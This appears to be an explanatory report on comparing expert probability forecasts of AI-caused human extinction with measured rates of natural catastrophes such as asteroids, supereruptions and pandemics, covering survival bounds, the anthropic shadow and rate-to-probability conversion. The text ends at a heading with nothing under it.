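# Comparing Expert Forecasts of Technological Catastrophe with the Measured Rates of Natural Disasters

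## What is being compared when a forecast is set beside a natural disaster?

People often try to convey the danger of a new technology by comparing it with a natural disaster. For example, they compare the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity with the chance that an asteroid, a giant volcanic eruption or a natural pandemic will. Scientists estimate how often natural disasters happen from craters, layers of ash and written records. AI has never wiped out humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and the figure for AI comes from asking people how likely they think it is.

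Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, has compared the risk from AI with the risk from an asteroid. On 22 June 2023, he took part in a public debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Griffiths, 2023). Karl von Wendt's summary of the evening, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023), paraphrases LeCun as saying the risk is as small as that of an asteroid wiping us out. The campaign group PauseAI lists his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid" in its *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of public figures' estimates that AI will end in disaster. Both versions are secondhand, and they make different claims. In the debate summary the two risks are equal, while in PauseAI's version the risk from AI is lower than the asteroid's by an unstated amount and could even be zero.

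In May 2026, LeCun still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). By September, he was using a different comparison. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports him as saying that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

The American public seemed to agree with LeCun at least in ranking an asteroid above AI as a risk. Between 7 and 11 April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear weapons came first, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to end humanity, followed by world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). AI came seventh, at 44%, ahead of only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). An asteroid impact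 ranked between an act of God and AI, so its share was between 44% and 62%. The asteroid still ranked above AI two years later, when YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll from August, 22% picked an asteroid and 16% picked robots or AI. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), from late September, the gap was wider, at 25% to 12%.

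These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of extinction. If all 1,000 respondents had thought an asteroid "somewhat likely" to wipe out humanity, the poll would have reported 100%, even though none of them would have been claiming certainty. YouGov collected opinions about both dangers, whereas LeCun's remark compares an opinion about AI with a danger that astronomers have tried to measure.

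### A rate and a degree of belief

A natural hazard is a damaging event that people do not cause, such as the impact of a large asteroid. Its base rate is the number of such events that have happened per unit of time. Suppose the ash around a volcano contains five layers from eruptions of a certain size or larger, laid down over 10,000 years. The base rate is 5 divided by 10,000, or 0.0005 eruptions a year. The return period is the average time between such eruptions, which is one divided by the base rate, or 2,000 years. This is only an average, so two eruptions can come within a century of each other, and 2,000 quiet years do not mean that another eruption is due.

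A rate like this can be wrong, but other people can find the mistake. Two geologists who study the same ash should arrive at about the same number, and a third who finds a sixth layer can correct their estimate.

A forecast probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly somebody expects an event. Someone who gives a 0.05 (or 5%) probability to extinction by AI has weighed arguments and evidence rather than counted past events, and expects extinction about as strongly as they would expect to draw one particular ball from a bag of twenty. Somebody else can weigh the same arguments and say 50%, with no physical record, such as layers of volcanic ash, to settle the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%. Axios quotes Hinton as saying of people who produce such numbers, "They're just giving you their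 gut feeling."

Gut feelings can be good or bad, and we can tell which if a person has made many forecasts whose outcomes are known. About 70% of the events to which a good forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. Researchers use scores built on this idea to identify superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics, such as whether a government will fall before the end of the year. This test can't be used for extinction, because nobody has a record of past extinction forecasts to score, and checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are any good would require millions of them.

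Forecasts also depend on elicitation, the procedure for collecting them, which includes the wording of the question, the format of the answer and any examples people see first. In 2025, YouGov's respondents ticked causes of extinction on a list. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of such dangers, instead asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability, and counts how many mention AI unprompted.

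When researchers survey many people, they usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. If five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1%, while the average is about 11%, nearly all of it from the 50% answer. Answers this far apart are common in the field, so writers often describe gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The gap between 0.01% and 1% is two orders of magnitude.

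The line between a measured rate and a judgement is less clean than all this suggests. No asteroid has ever driven humans extinct. What astronomers and geologists can estimate is how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth. To get from there to extinction somebody has to supply a second number:

rate of extinction by asteroid = rate of large impacts × P(extinction | large impact)

The last term is a conditional probability, written P(A|B), which is the probability of one event if another has happened. Here it is the chance that everyone dies once a large asteroid has struck. Models of dust, darkness and failed harvests can inform it, but there is no record of human extinctions from which to measure it. So even LeCun's asteroid estimate is partly a judgement, though it also relies on a solid count. There has never been a nuclear holocaust to count, so LeCun's newer comparison, from 2026,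 is between two degrees of belief.

### Likelier, worse, or more deserving of effort

These comparisons often confuse the questions of which event is more likely, which would be worse, and which deserves more effort. The answer isn't always the same event. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and a plague has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion. The flood is 100,000 times as likely. The plague would be far worse if it came, and it's also worse on average, with 1,000 expected deaths a year compared with the flood's 100. Yet preventing the flood may still be the better use of money if a cheap wall would stop it and nobody knows how to stop the plague.

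Respondents to the 2023 YouGov poll rated AI a less likely cause of human extinction than an asteroid, but more of them were worried about it. 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, compared with 37% for an asteroid. The poll therefore supports both the claim that Americans fear AI more than asteroids and the claim that they think AI is less likely to wipe us out, so an answer to one question can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other. The severity of the outcome can hardly explain the difference, since both questions were about the end of the human race. Respondents may have pictured the AI disaster as coming sooner, or as something people could still prevent, but we can't determine that from the poll.

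Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not want politicians to put it first. In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters at the end of May and start of June 2026, 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

There are good reasons to prioritize dangers by more than their likelihood. The careers charity 80,000 Hours places AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list of pressing problems, and the public's answers to YouGov did not match that list. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* attributes part of the mismatch to neglect, because the charity considers a problem more pressing when it gets less attention than it should. This way of ranking concerns where an extra hour of work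 would do the most good, which may not be on the likeliest danger.

The best-known public statement about AI and extinction is also about priority. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. If Anyone Builds It's web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reproduces the statement and names many of the scientists who signed it. A scientist could sign it and still think a pandemic much more likely than extinction from AI. The statement therefore doesn't rebut LeCun's asteroid comparison, which is about likelihood.

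### Why people make the comparison anyway

Very small probabilities mean little to most of us. One in 10,000 and one in a million both sound like "practically never", though the first is a hundred times more likely. Comparing them with familiar dangers makes them easier to grasp, and PauseAI includes such dangers in its list of estimates. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (a one in six chance with one bullet in a six-shot revolver) is just below the estimate of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A year of weekly BASE jumps, which are parachute jumps from cliffs and buildings, is a little above the superforecasters' estimate. LeCun's estimate is last among the humans', just above the yearly risk of a shark attack.

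The comparison only works if the listener has a fair idea of how big the reference risk is, and with asteroids that seems doubtful. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figure 80,000 Hours cites, puts the chance of extinction by asteroid at about one in a million. Yet at least 44% of YouGov's respondents called it at least somewhat likely, so "less likely than an asteroid" would not reassure them much. Their answer may have been sensible, because YouGov set no deadline when it asked about each cause, and an enormous impact may be reasonable to expect over a billion years or so.

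The other reason for comparing is to set priorities. Governments already pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids. If that money is well spent on a remote danger, consistency seems to require at least as much attention to any danger that is equally deadly, more probable and no harder to reduce. LeCun's claim reverses the argument. If an AI catastrophe is less probable than an asteroid disaster, the alarm about AI is out of proportion. Both arguments work only if the two probabilities can be ranked.

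### What has to match

To compare a forecast fairly with the measured rate of a natural disaster, a researcher has to match the outcome, period, assumptions and quality of evidence, or state where they differ.

"Doom" can mean the death of every human, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios points out, and a forecast depends heavily on which is meant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose estimates If Anyone Builds It quotes, gave a 20% chance in 2023 that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Either figure could be quoted as his probability of doom, though neither is a probability of extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in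 2022, used stricter definitions. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. This report uses both terms in roughly those senses from here on.

Writers omit the time period even more often. Ord's one in a million is for the next hundred years, but 80,000 Hours repeats it without a period. PauseAI's list gives the yearly risk of a shark attack alongside estimates that run to 2100, run to some years after a future invention, or have no end date. PauseAI itself warns that this makes comparison difficult.

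Forecasts also depend on the assumptions built into the question. Christiano's figures are conditional on someone building powerful AI, whereas an unconditional probability would also count the worlds in which nobody does. Some surveys tell people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes any future where an asteroid has already struck. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related objection to single figures, that they hide what the speaker expects society to do, so a person who thinks disaster is unavoidable can give the same number as a person who thinks we could avoid it but won't.

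Evidence is the hardest of the four to match, because a count of craters and a survey of experts will never be equally good. But a comparison can still state how far off each number might be. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was asked for the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," which is a tenfold range.

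## How well are the rates of natural catastrophes known?

Measured rates of natural catastrophes can be nearly as uncertain as guesses, though the uncertainty varies by hazard. Even with thousands of years of ash to count, geologists' leading estimate of how often the largest volcanic eruptions happen spans a factor of nine, compared with a factor of ten for Legg's answer about AI. Measured rates also cover only how often an event happens, and its death toll has to be estimated separately.

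### Asteroids

Scientists can count craters to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. A bigger asteroid leaves a bigger crater, so a set of craters with known ages gives a rate for each size. But *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) notes that erosion wears craters away, and that the ages of many surviving craters are poorly known. The Moon has far less erosion, but most of its large craters come from an unusual burst of impacts about four billion years ago, so they are a poor guide to the normal rate.

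Astronomers can also search for asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth, then calculate from their number and orbits how often one should hit. Ćirković and colleagues consider these searches more important than craters for estimating today's danger, although astronomers can still use craters to check whether telescopes are missing a population of large, dark objects.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collect published rates for several hazards. An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km wide about once every 6 million years. They give no uncertainty range for either rate.

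Those are long-run averages, and astronomers can improve on them for the next century by tracking individual asteroids. Suppose kilometre-wide asteroids hit the Earth once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance of a hit in any one century about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers then find 90% of these asteroids, calculate their paths, and see that none of them will hit us this century. Only the undiscovered 10% could still hit us, so the chance falls to about 1 in 50,000. The estimate changed only because we learned more about the asteroids' paths, and it would have risen if one of those paths had led to the Earth.

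The calculation assumes that the missing asteroids are no more dangerous than the ones already found. It also leaves out comets from the far solar system, which astronomers can't list in advance. Still, it helps explain why Ord estimates the chance of extinction by asteroid in the next hundred years at one in a million, when the long-run rate for 5 km asteroids implies about a 1 in 60,000 chance of an impact in that time, whether or not it causes extinction.

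### Supereruptions

Volcanologists can't calculate the date of the next eruption, so they have to estimate eruption rates from the geological record.

Volcanologists measure the size of an eruption by its magnitude, which is the base-ten logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. Each whole step up the scale means ten times as much material. A supereruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it erupts at least a trillion tonnes.

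Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started with a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. One of the database's two serious faults was that suspiciously many magnitudes were whole numbers, partly because an older scale has only whole numbers. An eruption entered as 6.0 might therefore have been a 6.9. The researchers grouped eruptions into bins centred on the whole numbers to reduce the resulting error.

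The other fault was missing eruptions. The further back the researchers looked, the fewer eruptions they found, especially small ones. It's much more likely that evidence has vanished than that volcanoes have been erupting more often. For each size, the researchers judged by eye when the record became close to complete and discarded everything older. This left roughly the last 2,000 years for most sizes, and the full 100,000 years only for magnitudes of 7.5 and above.

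They then assumed that eruptions happen at random with a constant average rate, and fitted one smooth curve to all sizes. The many smaller eruptions help to determine the curve at large magnitudes, where there are few data. The database had only four eruptions with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5. The curve implied about three times as many, so perhaps eight have not been found.

The estimated return period for a supereruption was 17,000 years. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 5,200 and 48,000 years.

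The model might be wrong. Rougier and colleagues quote a range of 45,000 to 714,000 years from a 2004 study of 42 supereruptions from the last 36 million years, which barely overlaps with their own range. They argue that erosion and burial must have hidden many eruptions over that period, which would make the older estimate of the return period too long. That seems plausible to me, but their own estimate uses small eruptions to learn about huge ones, and they accept that this would be inappropriate if huge eruptions have a fundamentally different mechanism. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than a factor of nine.

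### Natural pandemics

Written records of epidemics include death tolls. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) lists 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with full figures for deaths and duration for 182 of them. The list stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics.

Each epidemic's intensity is the number of deaths per year divided by the number of people alive at the time. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 had the highest intensity in the collection, at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The intensities follow a distribution with a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are more common than the ordinary ones would suggest. Among severe epidemics, frequency is inversely proportional to intensity raised to the power of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as frequent (10^0.71 is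 about 5).

The number of epidemics that start each year has varied ninefold since 1600, so the researchers kept the curve fixed and let this number change. They estimate that a pandemic as intense as the one in 1918 had a return period of 91 years at the time. At the rate at which epidemics started from 2000 to 2019, the return period was 400 years, with a 95% interval from 332 to 489.

That estimate looks much more precise than the ones for volcanoes, but its interval accounts for much less of the uncertainty. The researchers calculated the interval by changing each recorded intensity at random by up to 50% and repeating the calculation. This tests the effect of errors in the old death counts, but not the method itself. When they used a conventional method that assumes a constant rate, they got 235 years, well outside the interval. In an insurance model cited in *Pandemic risk*, an influenza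 outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1.0% chance of occurring each year, which is a return period of 100 to 200 years. The journal issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so the 2021 figures are best treated as provisional.

A more serious problem with relying on past pandemics is that human activity can change how often they occur, unlike asteroid impacts. Cutting down a forest, for example, can bring people into contact with animals that carry unfamiliar viruses. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, and that environmental change was a major cause. They calculate that if the rate of emergence tripled from its present level, the return period of a 1918-scale pandemic would drop from 400 years to 127. Better vaccines and treatments reduce the death toll, but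 we can't estimate by how much from a record that stops in 1945.

Researchers try to deal with this by simulating the present world. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year. Its publisher, the Center for Global Development, gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people. These models include global travel, armed conflict and the spread of diseases from animals. They are more relevant to today than a list of seventeenth-century plagues, but they contain more assumptions.

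### From the event to the death toll

The rates so far measure how often the events happen. To get the rate of catastrophe or extinction, we have to multiply by the chance that the event kills a tenth of humanity, or everyone, as with LeCun's asteroid, and we have no measurements of those chances.

Pandemics come closest to having a measured death toll, but no epidemic in the collection by Marani and colleagues was intense enough to kill a tenth of humanity in five years. A common estimate for the 1918 pandemic is 32 million deaths, or about 1.7% of the people then alive. The highest estimate is 100 million, or about 5%.

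If we extend their curve anyway, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in a single year should happen roughly once every 3,000 years. It would be about 18 times as intense as the one in 1918, and the power of 0.71 makes it about eight times as rare. In a conference abstract from earlier in 2021, Marani and colleagues went much further along the curve, estimating that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now happen on average in less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment took one year. They based this estimate on historical epidemics, the most intense of which killed about one person in sixty.

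It is not known whether the curve holds that far out. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied pandemics over 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail, with a "potentially existential risk for humanity". Corral's reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), showed that a different curve, the log-normal, fits the same data about as well and makes the most extreme pandemics less likely. The two curves nearly coincide over the range of the data and separate beyond it, where extinction would be. Historical death counts therefore can't settle which curve is right, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how diseases behave.

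The estimated risk from asteroids depends heavily on how large an impact must be to threaten everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research that places impacts by asteroids about 1 km wide below the threshold for a global catastrophe. According to the same research, impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur compounds to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Counting only these impacts, and excluding those of kilometre-wide asteroids, makes the estimated risk thirty times smaller.

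There is at least one test case for supereruptions: Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago with a magnitude of 9.1, more than ten times the minimum size for a supereruption. Some researchers believe it nearly wiped out our ancestors, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list evidence against this. People in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, and most great ape species had no population crash at the time. However, those climate records are averages over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

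Toba erupted in a world of hunter-gatherers. A similar eruption today would affect eight billion people who depend on harvests and trade, but who also have food stores, governments and weather satellites. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that to kill everyone, a disaster would have to reach virtually all humans in all the environments we live in, and our attempts to respond would have to fail. The response could even be the most dangerous part. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

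Two volcanologists could agree that supereruptions happen every 17,000 years and still disagree about the danger. If one gives a supereruption a 1 in 10 chance of killing a tenth of humanity and the other gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, their estimated rates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100. That difference is much larger than the ninefold interval, and it comes entirely from their opinions about how deadly a supereruption would be.

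### What 200,000 years of survival imply

We can judge the risk of natural extinction without assessing each hazard separately. If natural extinction were likely in any given year, humans probably wouldn't still be here.

Call the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes *m*. This includes causes that nobody has thought of. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and if *m* stays the same, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)^*T*. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so we can try different values of *m* and see how lucky we would have had to be:

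| Yearly chance of extinction (*m*) | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 14,500 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 8 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues published these limits. They consider it almost certain that *m* is below 1 in 14,000 (the one-in-a-million row, rounded) and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, makes *T* ten times as long and lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

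The 1 in 10 is the chance that we would have survived this long if *m* were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that *m* is higher than that. To calculate the chance that *m* is higher, we would also need to decide how plausible the different values of *m* were before we looked at the fossils.

The limit is an upper bound, so the true risk may be far lower. Extinction rates estimated from the fossil record of other mammals are well below the limit. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species.

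The same reasoning shows that our survival is weak evidence about how deadly any single event is. If supereruptions happen every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about 12 of them. Suppose each had a 17% chance of killing everyone. We would then have had about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving all 12, which is too high to rule out that level of risk. The record is therefore compatible with an extinction risk per supereruption anywhere from zero to about one in six, and narrowing that range requires expert judgment.

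The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since our ancestors faced them, so it can't be applied to nuclear weapons or AI. Natural diseases are a borderline case, because aeroplanes can now spread an infection that might once have died out locally. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have an annual chance above 1 in 1,000 of killing everyone, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the strictest limit.

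The bound also covers only extinction. The calculation would give the same result even if humanity had lost a tenth of its population fifty times in the last 200,000 years.

### The anthropic shadow

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation. If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be around to notice that *m* was high. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned against treating the long history of life as proof that cosmic disasters are rare, because any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous their universe is.

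Ćirković and colleagues argue that we underestimate the deadliest hazards because nobody could live to observe some histories, which they call the "anthropic shadow". In their example, an eruption as large as Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such Earths, 500 would have an eruption, and humans would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 Earths that still had people, 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The survivors would therefore estimate the chance of an eruption at 9%, when the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

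The bias disappears for events that humanity is certain to survive, so it has little effect on estimates of how often disasters kill a tenth of humanity. It also matters much less for asteroids that astronomers find by telescope, since they can see an asteroid heading for Earth whether or not an earlier one missed.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the anthropic shadow could distort their bound. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. If extinction were very likely each year, most of the few species that reached this step would have done so early and would have a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the shadow changes the limits by less than a factor of two,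 even if the step is extremely slow.

The correction can be much larger if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could develop science in under 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, so on this approach that survival would provide no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing varied that much between groups of humans, it probably wasn't fixed for the species.

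Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. The 1,000 Earths example starts from a known chance of 50% and shows what survivors would see. We know what we see and want to work out the true chance, and our survival is evidence for a low one.

We can check this with the same numbers. Suppose that there have been 11 periods of a million years, with one eruption, which humans survived. If the chance of an eruption is *P* per period and the chance of surviving one is *Q*, the probability of this history is

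11 × *P* × (1 − *P*)^10 × *Q*

With *Q* at 10%, the probability of the history we observe is about 0.05% if *P* is one half and about 3.9% if *P* is 1 in 11. That history is therefore about 72 times more likely if eruptions are as rare as they look. If the eruptions are harmless, so that *Q* is 100%, both probabilities are ten times as large and the ratio is still 72. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the ratio, so their observed frequency is as good a guide to *P* as the frequency of heads is to a coin's bias.

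Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have watched humanity die out, so her evidence has no survivorship bias, and she would conclude from our long survival that the risk is low. A human can study the same craters, ash and fossils. Thomas sees no reason for the human to reach a different conclusion merely because she is one of the survivors.

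On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were wrong to treat humanity's capacity for science as given and then ask what its long survival added. Becoming capable of science also required surviving, so it should count as evidence too. When Thomas counts it, the correction disappears and the original limits return, even with the fixed timetable.

I find the calculation convincing, but Thomas assumes that we should match our beliefs to the known chances of an event even when the event affects how many people ever exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. The answer makes little difference to the bound unless one believes in something close to the fixed timetable. The disagreement between two counts of supereruptions is a far bigger practical problem.

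The table below gives the rates of the events, with the survival bound in the last row. Only that row is about extinction.

| Hazard | Rate | Published interval | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | Once in 500,000 years | None listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Eroded craters and undiscovered objects |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | Once in 6 million years | None listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Very few past cases, and undiscovered objects |
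| Supereruption (magnitude 8 or more) | Once in 17,000 years | 5,200 to 48,000 years; an older study gives 45,000 to 714,000 | Missing eruptions, and the use of small eruptions to predict large ones |
| Pandemic as intense as that of 1918 | Once in 400 years (2021 figure, before the correction) | 332 to 489 years; other methods give 100 to 235 | Choice of method, and changes in how often new diseases emerge |
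| Extinction from all natural causes | Probably below 1 in 87,000 a year | Ceilings from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 870,000 | Which ancestors to count, and whether modern life has raised the risk |

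## How are the two numbers put on one scale?

Scientists usually give the risk of a natural disaster per year, while people who forecast an AI catastrophe usually give one probability for everything up to a date such as 2100. Suppose someone says that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone and an asteroid has a one in 100 million chance. We can't tell how much bigger the first risk is until we know that the 3% is for 78 years and the other number is for one. A researcher can put them on one scale in four steps:

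1. Choose one outcome, such as extinction, and use it for both risks.
2. Choose one period, with a start and an end.
3. Convert both numbers to a probability for that period, or both to a yearly rate.
4. Divide one by the other, and give a range for the answer.

It is easy to compare the probabilities of two different outcomes by mistake. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The experts' 3% is about 190 times the chance of Earth being hit by an asteroid at least 1 km wide, which is about 1 in 6,400 over 78 years. But that ratio compares extinction with a much milder outcome, because most impacts of that size would leave plenty of survivors. Ord estimates the chance of extinction by asteroid at one in a million per century, or one in 100 million a year, and using his estimate raises the ratio to about 38,000.

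### Converting between rates and probabilities

Suppose an event happens at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that the rate stays the same. The chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

p = 1 − exp(−rT)

Here exp(−rT) is the chance of getting through all *T* years without the event, and is almost equal to (1 − r)^T. To go the other way, from a probability to an average yearly rate, we use

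r = −ln(1 − p)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For very rare events, the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying the rate by the number of years, but for fairly likely events it gives a lower one. If a pandemic like the one in 1918 has a return period of 400 years, multiplying gives a 19.5% chance of one in the next 78 years, and the formula gives 17.7%. Over 400 years, multiplying gives 100%, but the actual chance is 63%, because some 400-year periods contain two or three such pandemics and others contain none.

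Physicists have made a worse mistake with a long period. Dar and colleagues calculated that ten years of experiments at a new particle collider had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects that even if their limit is valid, the probability of destroying the Earth within those 500 million years could still be high. The limit works out at 2 in a billion per year, so over 500 million years rT is at most 1. The formula then gives a maximum chance of destruction of 63%, though the true chance could be as low as zero.

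For the asteroid, *r* is one in 100 million and *T* is 78, which gives a probability of 0.000078%. The table lists this probability beside the two XPT forecasts.

| Cause of extinction | Probability over 78 years | Average yearly rate | Probability compared with asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid (Ord) | 0.000078%, or 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| AI (median superforecaster) | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | about 4,900 times |
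| AI (median AI expert) | 3% | 1 in 2,560 | about 38,000 times |

Dividing the yearly rates instead of the probabilities gives 39,000 in the last row. The difference is trivial here but grows as the forecast probability rises, so it's best to say whether a ratio uses rates or probabilities.

Ord's figure is partly a judgement, so these ratios need a range. We can get the lower end from a much more pessimistic estimate of the asteroid risk. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. If every one of them killed everyone, and astronomers had not tracked any, the chance of extinction by asteroid in 78 years would be about 1 in 77,000. The 3% forecast would then be about 2,300 times as high, and the 0.38% forecast about 290 times. On these figures, AI is between 290 and 38,000 times as likely as an asteroid to cause extinction by 2100. That range covers the disagreement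 about asteroids and the gap between the two medians, but not the possibility that both groups of forecasters are badly wrong about AI.

By the same arithmetic, anyone who says that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction by 2100 is giving AI a probability below 1 in 1.3 million, or below 1 in 77,000 if they use the higher estimate of asteroid risk.

### A danger that changes over time

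The yearly rate for asteroids should be about the same in 2099 as it was in 2022, but the rate for AI almost certainly won't be, because the machines people worry about did not exist in 2022. A 3% forecast works out to an average of 1 in 2,560 a year, but there may be no year in which the rate is actually 1 in 2,560.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains the difference using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as we remain exposed to it. A step risk comes all at once, during or just after a risky event such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. Once the step is over, either the disaster has happened or that danger has passed.

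The average rate for a step risk therefore applies only within the period of the forecast. At 1 in 2,560 a year, the chance of extinction over 1,000 years would be 32%, but someone who expects a single dangerous transition this century might still put the chance over that period at 3%.

To solve this, we compare the risks one period at a time. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 puts the chance of extinction by AI at 0.01% by 2030, 0.5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. These numbers are invented, but they follow the common view that the danger will grow. To find the rate between 2030 and 2050, we first divide the chance of surviving until 2050 (99.5%) by the chance of surviving until 2030 (99.99%). This gives the chance that humanity survives those 20 years if it reaches 2030, which we then convert into a rate with the second formula.

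| Period | Average yearly rate for AI | Rate compared with asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 1,250 times |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 4,100 | 25,000 times |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 2,000 | 51,000 times |
| Whole period | 1 in 2,560 | 39,000 times |

The average for the whole period is about 31 times too high for the years before 2030 and somewhat too low for the years after 2050. If the risk rose more steeply, the forecaster could believe that an asteroid is more likely than AI to kill everyone this year, but that AI is thousands of times more likely than an asteroid to kill everyone this century. Two people who seem to disagree about AI and asteroids may only be thinking about different years.

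Some decisions depend on the risk per year rather than per century. McAleese considers the effect of building superintelligence a year later. He uses Ord's estimate that all natural risks together have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, so a one-year delay adds a risk of about one in a million. He guesses that an extra year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much. He calls this guess very uncertain, but even if the true reduction were 1,000 times smaller, waiting would still lower the overall risk. That conclusion assumes natural disasters are the only other danger, but waiting also means another year of exposure to man-made dangers such as nuclear war, which could be much larger.

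### How astronomers compare one asteroid with the rest

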